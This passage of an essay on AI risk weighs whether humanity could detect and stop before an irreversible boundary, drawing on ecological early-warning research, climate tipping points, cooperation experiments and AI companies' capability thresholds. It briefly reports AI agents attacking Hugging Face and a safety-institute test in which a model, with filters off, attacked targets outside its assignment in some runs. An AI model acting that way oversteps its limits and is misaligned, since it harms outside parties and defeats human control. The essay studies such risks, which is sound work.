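The evidence reasonably supports the first premise in software, and the third as an account of the past. The second is plausible but unmeasured. The fourth is false if it means that no company can halt, and untested if it means that none could stay halted. The claim that the loss of influence would be permanent is conjecture, because it requires the other premises to hold in every major country for as long as people might try to reverse the process. Some researchers are still confident. Kulveit and colleagues quote Andrew Critch's personal estimate of a 50% chance that humanity gradually cedes control to AI and dies out as a result, but they believe that people can still intervene.

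A company's refusal to hand its own work to AI would probably change very little by itself, because its customers and staff could go to a competitor. Anthropic's refusal to let its existing models be used in autonomous weapons is a partial example. According to Amodei's post, reprinted by NDTV Profit, the company kept to its refusal in the face of legal sanctions, and no other AI company did the same. So a company can keep refusing and survive, but anyone who wants AI for such weapons can look elsewhere. Amodei also defends an earlier statement that fully autonomous weapons might one day be needed to protect democracy, so Anthropic's refusal may not be permanent.

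One company's refusal reduces risk much more if it leads others to agree on a common rule. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of lasting disempowerment is 30% if everyone carries on, 29% if one company refuses and the rest continue, and 10% under a common rule. The overall risk falls to about 28% if the refusal has a 5% chance of bringing the rule about, and to 19.5% if it has a 50% chance. But if the company that refuses is the most careful one, a less careful rival may take its place, and the risk could rise.

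The same reasoning suggests that it is better to resist the steps that weaken people's ability to go back, such as closing the last training course for human air traffic controllers or automating the police, than to refuse the first step. Letting AI correct spelling or write routine code brings real benefits, and people can still reverse it. A single company can't decide most of the steps that weaken this ability for a whole society, but voters can while governments still depend on their citizens.

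## Evidence that a boundary is near or already behind

People who want to stop before a boundary need some sign that it is close. Fermi had a reliable theory, but nobody has one for a coral reef, an ocean current or an economy. Researchers have therefore looked for signs that many kinds of system show before they tip, whatever the mechanism.

### Critical slowing down

A system with a stable state is like a ball in a valley that rolls back when a disturbance pushes it up the side. Before some kinds of tipping point, the valley becomes shallower, so the ball takes longer to return. Researchers call this critical slowing down. Marten Scheffer and colleagues reviewed the idea in *Nature* in 2009, and a chapter of *Expecting the Unexpected* (Dakos, 2011) builds on that review.

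The chapter derives the effect from a simple equation for a state $x$:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \gamma(x-a)(x-b)$$

The stable value is $a$, and the larger value $b$ marks the edge of the valley. After a small push away from $a$, the system returns at the rate $\lambda = \gamma(b-a)$. If a change in conditions halves the distance between $a$ and $b$, recovery takes twice as long, and when $a$ and $b$ meet, the system does not recover. In more realistic models the rate may not be exactly proportional to the distance, but it still falls as the distance shrinks.

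Researchers can disturb a pond and time its recovery. They can't do this to an ocean, but storms and other random events disturb it constantly, and slow recovery changes the pattern of its fluctuations. For a system that returns to balance at rate $\lambda$ under random noise of strength $\sigma$,

$$\text{variance} = \frac{\sigma^2}{2\lambda} \qquad \text{autocorrelation over time } t = e^{-\lambda t}$$

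Variance measures how widely the system fluctuates, and autocorrelation measures how closely its state resembles its state a time $t$ earlier. With $\sigma = 1$ and $t = 1$, they change as follows:

| Recovery rate $\lambda$ | Variance | Autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.61 |
| 0.1 | 5.0 | 0.90 |

When recovery is slow, the effect of one disturbance has not faded when the next arrives, so the effects accumulate and raise the variance. Larger disturbances can also raise the variance. If $\sigma$ rose from 1 to about 3.2 while $\lambda$ stayed at 1, the variance would again be 5, but the autocorrelation would stay at 0.37. Checking both measures is therefore safer.

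*Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011) reports a test of the method on a whole lake. Researchers gradually added top predators over three years to destabilise its food web, and monitored a neighbouring lake for comparison. Warning signs appeared in the altered lake more than a year before its food web had finished changing.

### When the warning signs fail

Critical slowing down gives a warning only if the system approaches its tipping point slowly. A big enough shock can push even a very stable system into a different state, and its earlier fluctuations would not show that this was coming. *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013) makes this point about shifts that happen purely by chance.

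Fast change is another problem for prediction. *Predicting tipping points* (2026) includes cases in which changing conditions tip a system although its stable state never disappears. Similarly, someone can carry a full cup of coffee anywhere in a room if they walk slowly, but will spill it if they run. Measuring how steady the coffee was while they stood still would not predict the spill.

Even a slow approach to a boundary is hard to detect without a long record of the stable state. Boulton, Allison and Lenton (2014), in *Early warning signals of Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation collapse*, found that these signals gave up to 250 years' warning of a collapse in a detailed climate model, but only after about 550 years of monitoring. Real records are usually much shorter and often have gaps.

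The signs can also appear when no disaster is coming. Dakos notes that recovery may slow before a change that is large but smooth and easy to reverse. Many systems may also have no sharp threshold. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026) cites a large analysis of field data in which ecosystems rarely showed a detectable threshold response to a small change in pressure.

AI development has almost every feature that makes the method fail. AI capability is not fluctuating around a balance, conditions change from month to month, and the record of widespread use is only a few years long. Measuring the institutions around AI might make more sense, for example by timing how long a hospital takes to return to normal after its software fails. If the hospital took longer each year to recover from similar failures, that would suggest it was losing resilience. But staff cuts or more complicated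 equipment could also slow recovery, and recovery times would not show how much resilience was left.

### Forecasting the collapse of an ocean current

The best-known attempt to date a tipping point from such signs concerns the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation, a system of currents that carries warm surface water north and cold deep water south. Its collapse would severely affect the climate around the North Atlantic. *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* (Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, 2023) estimated that the collapse would come around the middle of this century.

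Scientists have measured the circulation continuously only since 2004, so Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen used sea surface temperatures from part of the North Atlantic as a substitute. Their monthly record runs from 1870 to 2020, and they subtracted twice the global average change to remove the effect of global warming. Variance and autocorrelation, calculated over 50-year stretches, rose above their earlier natural range around 1970.

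To turn this into a date, they assumed that the circulation was heading for a common type of tipping point, where the stable state meets the edge of its valley and disappears. They also assumed the pressure on it had grown at a constant rate since 1924. Near such a point, the square of the recovery rate is proportional to how much further conditions have to change. The squared rate should therefore fall along a straight line and reach zero at the tipping point, much as Fermi's inverse neutron counts did. The line reaches zero in 2057. If this is right, conditions had gone 72% of the way by 2020, and the recovery rate had fallen by almost half.

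A second method gave an estimate of 2065, with a 95% confidence interval from 2037 to 2109. The interval is valid only if the model is roughly correct, as Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen acknowledge. When they subtracted the global average change once instead of twice, the estimate moved from 2065 to 2123.

*Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components* (Ben-Yami, Morr and colleagues, 2024) tested the second method on 10,000 simulated records from a system that had no tipping point. The method predicted a tipping date for every record, because it assumes that the system will tip and estimates only when.

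The temperature data were another problem. Early measurements were sparse, and the compilers of the dataset filled the gaps in a way that smoothed out fluctuations. Sea temperatures therefore look less variable in the early decades than they were, which makes the variance seem to rise over time. With other datasets, the same method gave dates as late as the 3000s. Once Ben-Yami and colleagues allowed for the uncertainties in the data, the possible dates ran from 2050 to infinity. They also doubt that the pressure on the circulation will keep growing linearly, since the logarithm of carbon dioxide would do so only in an extreme scenario of rapidly growing fossil fuel use.

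This criticism discredits the predicted date but not the whole warning. Ben-Yami and colleagues think it is much sounder to ask whether recovery has slowed than to predict when it will stop, and an earlier study led by Ben-Yami found that the slowing was still significant after allowing for errors in the data. That is evidence that the circulation has become less stable, which is a good reason to worry, but it doesn't show that a collapse is coming.

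Other evidence is mixed. In *Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course*, van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra (2024) simulated a collapse and looked for a physical warning sign instead of a statistical one. They chose the amount of fresh water that the circulation carries across the southern edge of the Atlantic, and concluded from it that the real circulation is heading towards tipping. However, *Limited impact of Greenland meltwater on abruptness and reversibility* reports that no model in the latest major UN climate assessment showed an abrupt collapse this century, although confidence in this result was lower than in earlier assessments. *Disentangled Fingerprints suggest no historical weakening of Atlantic Overturning and Subpolar Gyre* (2026) disputes that the circulation has weakened so far.

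*Key drivers of large scale changes in North Atlantic* estimates that scientists need at least 29 to 67 years of direct measurements to reliably detect a decline in the circulation. Counting from 2004, that means some time between 2033 and 2071. If Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen are right, the circulation could tip before then.

### What a warning sign is worth

Suppose a warning sign appears before 80% of collapses, but also in 20% of systems that are not going to collapse, and that 5% of all systems will collapse. These figures are illustrative. Out of 1,000 systems, 50 will collapse, and the sign appears in 40 of them. It also appears in 190 of the 950 that will survive. The probability that a system with the sign will collapse is

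$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.05}{0.8 \times 0.05 + 0.2 \times 0.95} \approx 0.17$$

Five out of six warnings are false, even though the sign precedes four out of five collapses. The sign is still useful because it more than triples the probability of collapse, from 5% to 17%. That increase may justify a cheap precaution, but probably not evacuating a city.

A stricter test gives fewer false alarms but misses more collapses. If it caught only 50% of collapses and had a false alarm rate of 5%, a warning would mean a 34% chance of collapse. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012) recommends working out this trade-off for the available data before relying on any warning sign. For an event that has never happened, such as the permanent loss of human control over AI, there are no past cases to show how often a test would catch it, and the 5% is also a guess.

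Beekeepers face the same question. A sick colony may recover more slowly from changes in hive temperature, but this helps only if it separates colonies that will die from colonies that will survive. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026) uses Bayes' theorem, the rule behind the calculation above, to check this and finds that the slower recovery does not give beekeepers a warning they can act on.

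Researchers can also overestimate how reliable a warning sign is by testing it only on systems known to have collapsed. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) compares this mistake with one made in a Californian criminal trial. An expert witness calculated that a random person had less than a 1 in 12 million chance of matching the description the victim gave, and the prosecution treated this as the chance that the defendant was innocent. But several innocent people in a large city might match, so the state's supreme court reversed the conviction in 1968.

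Boettiger and Hastings simulated animal populations that die out if they fall below a critical size. They kept conditions constant, so no population was approaching a tipping point, but 266 died out by chance. Variance and autocorrelation were more likely to be rising just before these collapses than in the simulations as a whole. A population that dies out by chance usually does so in a quick run of losses. Each count during such a run is close to the one before and far from the population's usual size, which looks like slow recovery.

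This weakens some of the best-known evidence for critical slowing down. Dakos, Scheffer and colleagues (2008), in *Slowing down as an early warning signal for abrupt climate change*, found rising autocorrelation before eight abrupt climate shifts in the Earth's past, but they chose those periods because a shift had followed. If chance caused some of the shifts, the rising autocorrelation before them may mean nothing. The lake experiment avoids this problem because the researchers chose both lakes before knowing what would happen.

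### The delay between crossing and harm

People may not notice for years that they have crossed a boundary. Dakos describes how overfishing and nutrient pollution put Caribbean coral reefs under growing stress in the 1960s and 1970s. A hurricane damaged the reefs in 1981, and they seemed to recover, as they had from many earlier storms. Then a disease killed nearly all the sea urchins, which had kept the algae short by grazing. The algae took over, and the corals crashed and had still not returned by 2011. The reefs had come to depend heavily on one species, although observers in 1982 had good reason to think the reefs were resilient.

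In *Catastrophes, Delays, and Learning* (2020), the economists Matti Liski and François Salanié study how reassuring a period without disaster should be. In their model, pushing a quantity such as pollution to an untried level may trigger a catastrophe that arrives after a random delay. At any moment, a disaster may therefore already be on its way because of past actions.

Suppose people are 30% sure that they have crossed a line, and that a crossed line has a 10% chance of causing visible harm each year. After $n$ years without harm, their belief should be

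$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.9^{\,n}}{0.3 \times 0.9^{\,n} + 0.7}$$

After five quiet years it has fallen only to 20%. How fast it falls depends on the delay, as these illustrative cases show:

| Yearly chance of visible harm if the line is crossed | Belief after 5 quiet years | Belief after 20 quiet years |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | Almost 0% |
| 10% | 20% | 5% |
| 2% | 28% | 22% |

If harm usually follows quickly, a few quiet years settle the question. If it takes decades, they tell us almost nothing.

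The calculation also assumes that people stopped after the suspicious step. Suppose they take another step each year, with a 5% chance of crossing the line if they haven't already. After five years without visible harm, they would put the chance that they have crossed it at about 35%, higher than at the start, because the new steps add more risk than the quiet years rule out. A company that releases a more capable AI model every few months is in this position if the harm from a model takes years to appear. If people stop for a while and no harm appears, they have less reason to suspect the earlier steps, and in Liski and Salanié's model the best policy can be to stop and later resume.

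Reversing the change, where possible, is a more direct test than waiting. When too many nutrients flow into a clear lake, algae can turn it murky. If the lake stays murky after nutrients return to their earlier level, it has crossed a boundary. A company that relies on AI could run a similar test by working without it for a month.

Researchers may be unable to date a tipping point even in hindsight. *Early warning signals of the termination of the African Humid Period(s)* uses a core of ancient sediment to study how two periods ended in which North Africa was much wetter than it is now. The climate flickered between wet and dry for more than a thousand years before each transition, so there are several plausible moments at which the change to a dry climate became inevitable.

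### Whether survival is reassuring

Russell's prediction of 1951 did not come true, but this may not mean that the danger was smaller than he thought. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) that any history people can study may make the world look safer than it is, because nobody would be alive to study a history that ended in human extinction.

Let $P$ be the chance that some event, such as a giant asteroid impact, happens during a certain period, and let $Q$ be the chance that it kills everyone if it does. Among the worlds whose inhabitants survive, the share with such an event in their past is

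$$\frac{P(1-Q)}{1-PQ}$$

With illustrative values of 0.5 for $P$ and 0.9 for $Q$, this is about 9%. Survivors who treated their own history as a fair sample would greatly underestimate how often such events happen. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom call the missing part of the record the anthropic shadow.

The philosopher Teruji Thomas argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) that there is no such bias when people use the historical record to estimate the risk. The probability of an uneventful history is $1-P$ whether the event would have killed everyone or only left a crater, so such a history is equally good evidence for a low $P$ in both cases. The figure of 9% comes from counting only the worlds that survived, which ignores how unlikely survival was if the danger was great.

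The philosopher John Leslie's story of a firing squad illustrates the same point. Fifty marksmen fire at a prisoner, and all of them miss. The prisoner is entitled to think they missed on purpose, since that is much more likely than fifty accidental misses. The misses still need an explanation, even though the prisoner had to survive to wonder about them.

Thomas's reply seems right, although it depends on treating one's own existence as evidence, and philosophers disagree about how to do that. It is also less reassuring than it might seem. If nuclear weapons had carried a 1% risk of catastrophe every year since 1945, humanity would still have had a 44% chance of avoiding one for the 81 years to 2026. Avoiding one for that long is good evidence against a yearly risk of 10%, but very weak evidence against a risk of 1%. Humanity's longer record of survival is also very weak evidence about the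 risk from a technology that did not exist for most of that time.

### The fire-alarm debate

A warning sign helps only if people act on it. Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) argues that before AI can match people at almost any mental task (AGI), no event will make it generally acceptable to treat the danger as urgent.

Yudkowsky starts with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where people were filling in questionnaires. The smoke was reported by 75% of participants who were alone, but by only 10% of those who sat with two actors who ignored it. Yudkowsky thinks people look to others to decide whether there is an emergency, while those others are trying to look calm. A fire alarm may be weaker evidence of a fire than smoke is, but everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody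 looks foolish for leaving.

Yudkowsky expects no equivalent for AGI, because experts will disagree about what each advance means until very late. Even the people closest to a breakthrough can misjudge it. He recalls that in 1939 Fermi was 90% confident that a self-sustaining chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before producing one himself.

Replying in *Beyond fire alarms* (2021), the researcher Katja Grace doubts that fire alarms mainly work this way, since people often ignore them, and points out that groups respond to many dangers without any alarm. She agrees that fear of looking silly can keep people from acting, but thinks there are other ways to overcome it. If she is right, the lack of a single decisive event is much less of an obstacle, because evidence can build up and respected people can make concern normal by voicing it.

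The events of 2026 support both Grace and Yudkowsky. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Dario Amodei called for AI companies to slow down, Sam Altman backed the proposal, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right," according to the newsletter Telling the Future. People are less likely to look foolish for repeating a worry that the heads of three leading AI companies have expressed, which is the kind of change Grace had in mind. But people still disagreed about whether the attack was a warning sign, much as Yudkowsky predicted. Jon Crowcroft, a professor of communications systems at Cambridge, blamed it on incompetent network security and saw no sign of superintelligence in it.

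### Claims that the singularity has arrived

Some people say the boundary is already behind us. In the 1950s, the mathematician John von Neumann spoke of an approaching "singularity" in history, "beyond which human affairs, as we know them, could not continue". In 1993, the writer Vernor Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and he called what would follow a singularity too. In 2026, according to Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*, Musk and Altman said that AI may have reached the singularity.

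Musk pointed to AI systems that had hacked outside computers and solved open problems in mathematics. These are real achievements, but in Live Science's account neither man names a test that AI could have failed. Anyone looking back can find impressive events in almost any year. Their claim would be easier to check if they said what should now be different. For example, if a singularity is a point beyond which nobody can predict technology, forecasts of AI progress should have become much less accurate, which researchers could check.

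The neuroscientist Anil Seth thinks people will be able to identify a singularity only in hindsight. He warns that from any point on an exponential curve, the past looks flat and the future looks impossibly steep. If something doubles every year, each year adds as much as everything achieved before it, so the feeling of being at a turning point is not evidence of one.

Existing tests don't settle the question either. ARC-AGI-3 measures whether AI can learn unfamiliar tasks that people can solve. The best score in July 2026 was about 30%. On 3 September, the ARC Prize Foundation, which designed the test, gave GPT-6 Astra 62.7% on its standard set-up and 99.9% on one that used features designed by OpenAI. The results showed how fast AI was improving at such tasks, but the foundation said it was not claiming that the model was AGI.

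The psychologist Gary Marcus calls the claim that AI has passed the singularity "laughable". He and the researcher Miles Brundage listed ten tasks that AI should do as well as the best human experts before anyone calls it AGI, including writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay and making a Nobel-calibre discovery. The list is useful because people can check AI against it and find out if they were wrong. But it measures what AI can do rather than what people can still prevent. In Kokotajlo's scenario about persuasion tools, the people working on safety would be past their point of no return even if AI had failed most of the ten tasks.

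## Drawing a line when the real boundary is unknown

People who can't locate a boundary can still agree to stop at a line well short of where they think it is. Such a line gives everyone the same place to stop, is harder to weaken gradually than a general intention to be careful, and leaves room for error about where the real boundary is.

### Schelling fences

The economist Thomas Schelling noticed that people who can't communicate often coordinate by choosing whatever stands out. When he asked people where they would go to meet someone in New York without having agreed on a place, many chose Grand Central Station. Economists call such a choice a Schelling point.

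Scott Alexander's *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012) applies this idea to slippery slopes. Alexander imagines that someone offers Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that makes him 1% less reluctant to commit murder. Gandhi could do a lot of good with the money, and he would behave almost exactly as before. But the pill also makes him slightly less reluctant to take the next one, and if he keeps taking pills, he ends up a murderer.

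Unlike Quinn's self-torturer, who wants the same things throughout, Gandhi can't trust his later self to keep to a plan, because each pill changes what he wants. Alexander suggests that Gandhi set a limit of five pills and give his most valuable possessions to a friend, who will destroy them if he takes a sixth. After five pills, Gandhi would like to move the limit to ten, but not enough to lose those possessions.

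A limit of four or six would have worked about as well, as long as Gandhi and his friend both knew it. A shared limit also helps a group resist gradual change. Suppose a third of a city's residents would protest if AI planned police patrols, a third if it ordered arrests, and a third if it controlled armed robots. If each group protests only at its own limit, the city council never faces more than a third of the residents at once. If they all agree to protest when AI orders an arrest, the council faces all of them at once.

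Some lines are easier to defend than others. Schelling pointed out that the armies of the Second World War could keep to "no gas" without negotiating, whereas "some gas" would have raised the questions of how much, where and against whom. A ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons is similarly clear, but a ban on models that score above 70 on some test is easier to erode, because a developer can always argue that 71 is hardly different. An obvious line may still be far from the real boundary, on either side.

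### How wide the safety margin should be

The safety margin is the distance between the drawn line and the estimated boundary. A wide margin makes an accidental crossing less likely, but people give up more of the technology's benefits. If each unit of progress is worth $b$ and crossing the boundary does harm $H$, the value of stopping at level $x$ is

$$V(x) = b\,x - H \times P(\text{the boundary lies below } x)$$

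It is worth going one unit further only if $b$ is greater than $H$ times the added chance of crossing. If errors in the estimate follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, the best margin is

$$m = \sigma\sqrt{2\ln\frac{H}{b\,\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}}$$

as long as stopping short of the estimate is worthwhile at all. In these illustrative cases, the estimated boundary is at 100 and the technology can't advance beyond 150:

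| Case | $\sigma$ | $b$ | $H$ | Best margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 1 | 1,000 | 27 |
| The estimate is twice as precise | 5 | 1 | 1,000 | 15 |
| Progress is worth five times as much | 10 | 5 | 1,000 | 20 |
| People can reverse nine crossings in ten without harm | 10 | 1 | 100 | 17 |

Under the starting assumptions, people should stop at 73, a margin of 27 below the estimated boundary, which leaves about a 0.3% chance that they have already crossed the real one. Doubling the precision of the estimate almost halves the margin, while making the harm ten times worse widens it only to 35.

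The margin grows this slowly because a bell curve makes large errors extremely unlikely, and nobody has shown that they are that rare in estimates about AI. If the boundary were equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 200, each unit of progress would add a 0.5% chance of crossing it. With $H = 1{,}000$, the expected harm from each unit would be 5, five times its benefit, so people should not start. With $H = 100$, the expected harm would be 0.5, half the benefit, so they should not stop. No line in between would be best in either case, so a moderate margin makes sense only if people have some idea of where the danger begins.

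The formula also assumes that people stop exactly at the line. A developer that tests its models only occasionally may overshoot. For example, if capability can rise by 8 units between tests, the developer has to act at 65 to be sure of staying below 73.

When crossing the boundary is irreversible, people have another reason to stop early, because they can move the line later if they learn that they stopped too soon. But they won't get back what they lost in the meantime, which may include lives that a new medicine would have saved.

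### If-then commitments and risk limits

AI companies usually draw their lines as capability thresholds tied to if-then commitments. The developer promises that if a model can do a certain dangerous thing, certain safeguards will be in place before the developer goes further. Holden Karnofsky, in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), gives the example of a model that could guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction. Its developer would have to ensure that ordinary users couldn't easily get this help.

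Someone who expects such a model in two years and someone who expects it in twenty can both accept this arrangement, because the rule places little burden on developers until the model exists. But developers have to recognise the capability when it arrives. A successful test proves that a model can do something, but a model may fail only because the testers didn't find the right way to prompt it. Developers can allow for this by treating success at an easier task as a warning.

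Capability is also only a rough guide to danger. If one company offers a model to 5,000 customers whose identities it has checked, and another lets anyone download an identical model, the second company probably creates more risk.

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), therefore discuss limits on the risk itself. Such a limit might say that a model must not raise the chance of a cyberattack causing a given amount of damage by more than a given number of percentage points. This is more principled than a capability threshold, because it says directly how much danger people are willing to accept, but it is harder to apply. Suppose the limit for a certain kind of attack is one in a thousand per year. A company estimates a 10% chance that someone attempts the attack, a 10% chance that the safeguards fail and a 5% chance that the attack then succeeds. The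 risk is one in 2,000, which is acceptable. If each estimate is too low by a factor of two, the risk is one in 250, four times the limit. (All these figures are illustrative.)

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung recommend that companies use risk limits to help set their capability thresholds, then base decisions mainly on those thresholds. They think regulators should ultimately decide how much risk is acceptable, since the public bears most of it.

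Critics object that companies describe most of their current thresholds in words, without numbers. In October 2024, the risk-management group SaferAI criticised Anthropic for replacing fairly precise thresholds with more qualitative ones. OpenAI's thresholds have the same weakness. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, a model could reach the top level for cybersecurity by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in "many" well-protected critical systems without human help. It is unclear whether twenty systems would count as "many". A number would make it harder for the company to decide what the threshold means after seeing the results, though the threshold could still be wrong, since a company can measure the wrong thing precisely.

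### OpenAI's Critical designation

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework has two main levels of dangerous capability. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity at launch, which the company described as a precaution.

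OpenAI acted without waiting for proof that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra was dangerous. On 7 August, it announced that it "cannot rule out" that Astra was at the Critical level. According to Reuters, it also paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls.

Applying stricter controls can be sensible even if the model is probably below the Critical threshold. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 20% chance that a model is Critical, that stricter controls do 1 unit of harm, and that working on a Critical model without them does an expected 50 units. Going ahead without the controls then does an expected 10 units of harm, compared with 1 unit for applying them, so OpenAI should apply them even though they are 80% likely to be unnecessary.

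On 1 September, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, its first model at that level. Two days later, the company began releasing it to a limited set of organisations, with wider access to follow. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full capabilities. Reaching the Critical level therefore changed the conditions of Astra's release but didn't prevent it.

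Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggest that the caution was justified. The institute switched off the filters that OpenAI uses to block dangerous cyber activity and tested a pre-release version of Astra on tasks in a simulation. According to The Next Web, the model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%. These figures don't show how often the released version would do the same with its filters on.

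The precautionary trigger seems to have worked as intended, but OpenAI itself wrote the threshold, judged that Astra had crossed it and decided which safeguards were sufficient. It also plans to offer less restrictive safeguards as it expands access. That may be reasonable if it learns that the current ones are stricter than necessary, but outsiders can't easily tell whether it has learned this or is gradually lowering its standards.

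### When a company moves its line

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to include a promise to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor and Transformer reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The new policy relies more on published safety plans and regular risk reports.

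Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world might become less safe. It also said that tests often left it unclear whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that a single company might need help from governments to provide the strongest safeguards.

Chris Painter of METR, which tests AI models, told *Time* that he worried about the loss of a clear tripwire. Without one, danger could grow gradually, with no single moment that raised the alarm. Critics can add that a promise to pause is useful mainly when a company has strong reasons not to pause, and that Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise in 2023.

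Anthropic's argument has some merit, since one company's pause prevents little if its rivals continue. A pause might do harm if Anthropic's safety research would have helped those rivals. But every company can reason the same way about the others, and if they all do, none of them will pause.

A better estimate of the boundary is a good reason to move a line in either direction. A rival's progress is different, because it gives a company more to lose by stopping but doesn't make the technology safer. In Alexander's story, Gandhi gave his friend something to destroy if Gandhi took another pill, because he expected to find good reasons to take one. Nobody outside Anthropic had comparable power to hold it to its promise. A company that wanted its line to last could require an outside body's consent to any change, or apply changes only to models it had not yet started to train.

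### The threshold experiments

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested how well groups avoid a shared catastrophe, which bears on whether companies or governments would do better if they drew the line together. They divided 400 students at the University of Magdeburg into 40 groups of ten. The instructions didn't mention the climate, so the results may also apply to other dangerous thresholds.

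Each student received €11, enough to buy 20 poker chips for a common pool. The first ten cost €0.10 each and the other ten €1 each. Every chip in the pool earned each member of the group €0.05. If the pool fell short of a threshold, everyone lost about €15. An extra €20, which the students couldn't spend on chips, ensured that nobody left in debt.

Half of the groups knew that the threshold was 150 chips. The others knew only that it was between 100 and 200, with every value equally likely. A computerised wheel chose the value after they had contributed. Before buying chips, each student proposed a target for the group and pledged a personal contribution, but neither was binding.

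| | Threshold known | Threshold uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Groups that avoided the catastrophe | 18 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Average proposed target | 151 chips | 167 chips |
| Average contribution by a group | 153 chips | 79 chips |

In the uncertain case, the students proposed higher targets but contributed about half as much. Sixteen of these 20 groups had no chance of avoiding the catastrophe. The other four had a chance of at most 20%, and none of them avoided it when the wheel was spun. Uncertainty about the size of the loss, which Barrett and Dannenberg tested separately, made no significant difference.

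Self-interest explains much of this. If the threshold is 150 and the nine other players contribute 15 chips each, the tenth player's 15 chips determine whether the group reaches it. Withholding the five expensive ones would save that player €4.75 after the lost return, but the resulting catastrophe would cost €15. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, an additional expensive chip lowers the risk of catastrophe by only one percentage point. The buyer pays €1 for the chip and gains €0.15 from the lower risk plus the usual €0.05 return. The same chip is worth €2 to the group as a whole, so each player would like the others to buy it.

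Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, asked how much uncertainty it takes for cooperation to fail. If the threshold lies within a range of $w$ chips, each chip lowers the risk by $1/w$. When everyone else contributes enough to be safe, a player has a selfish reason to do the same only if

$$\frac{15}{w} \ge 1 - 0.05, \quad\text{or}\quad w \le 15.8$$

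They compared five ranges, all centred on 150, with ten groups in each:

| Threshold | Groups certain to avoid catastrophe | Players who contributed at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The first and last rows match results from 2012, so they don't count as independent confirmation. With a range of 145 to 155, the six groups that weren't completely safe still had at least a 30% chance of avoiding the catastrophe. With a range of 140 to 160, every group suffered it. More precise science can therefore make little difference until the uncertainty becomes small enough, and then make a large difference.

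Telling people about an uncertain threshold is still better than telling them nothing. According to *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, groups cooperate more when they face an uncertain threshold than when they face none, though not enough to avoid crossing the threshold.

### What the experiments imply for AI agreements

When the threshold is known and the catastrophe is bad enough, "nature herself enforces an agreement", as Barrett puts it in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*. No one knows where the boundary for AI is with anything like the precision the students needed. An agreement that relied only on fear of crossing it would probably fail, even if every government wanted to stay on the safe side.

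Governments can instead draw a definite line and penalize crossing it. In the game with a range of 100 to 200, suppose nine players each contribute all 20 of their chips and the tenth keeps back the ten expensive ones. The tenth player saves €10, loses €0.50 in returns, and accepts a 10% risk of losing €15, for an expected gain of €8. A fine of more than €8 would remove the temptation, even though the real threshold would still be unknown. Barrett and Dannenberg's historical example is the Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty, which restricts trade with countries that don't take part.

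Several features of the game make it a poor model of AI. The students knew that a threshold existed and what crossing it would cost, whereas governments disagree about what makes AI dangerous, as Goldberg reports in *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*. The students' contributions also added up, so a generous player could make up for a stingy one. If one reckless developer could cause a catastrophe, the others' care would not prevent it. A student who contributed less also saved only a few euros, while a company that carries on when others stop might win an entire market.

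Other differences make cooperation easier. The students played the real game once, anonymously, with no way to punish each other, whereas governments deal with each other for decades and can offer rewards or threaten sanctions. Only a few companies can build the most advanced models, so an agreement might need fewer participants than a climate treaty. The experiments are good evidence that people need more than shared fear to stay behind an uncertain boundary, but given these differences, they don't show how likely an AI agreement is to fail.

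### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

In September 2025, campaigners launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* at the UN General Assembly. They urged governments to agree on international limits for AI by the end of 2026, with "robust enforcement mechanisms". By July 2026, more than 300 prominent people had signed, including 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award.

The campaign leaves the choice of specific lines to scientists and diplomats, but it gives examples. Some concern how people use AI, such as a ban on giving AI the authority to launch nuclear weapons. Others concern what AI systems can do, such as a ban on the uncontrolled release of AI agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure. The nuclear line is easier to draw, because governments can agree to it without knowing how capable a model must be before it becomes dangerous. The campaign says that the United States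 and China have already accepted the principle.

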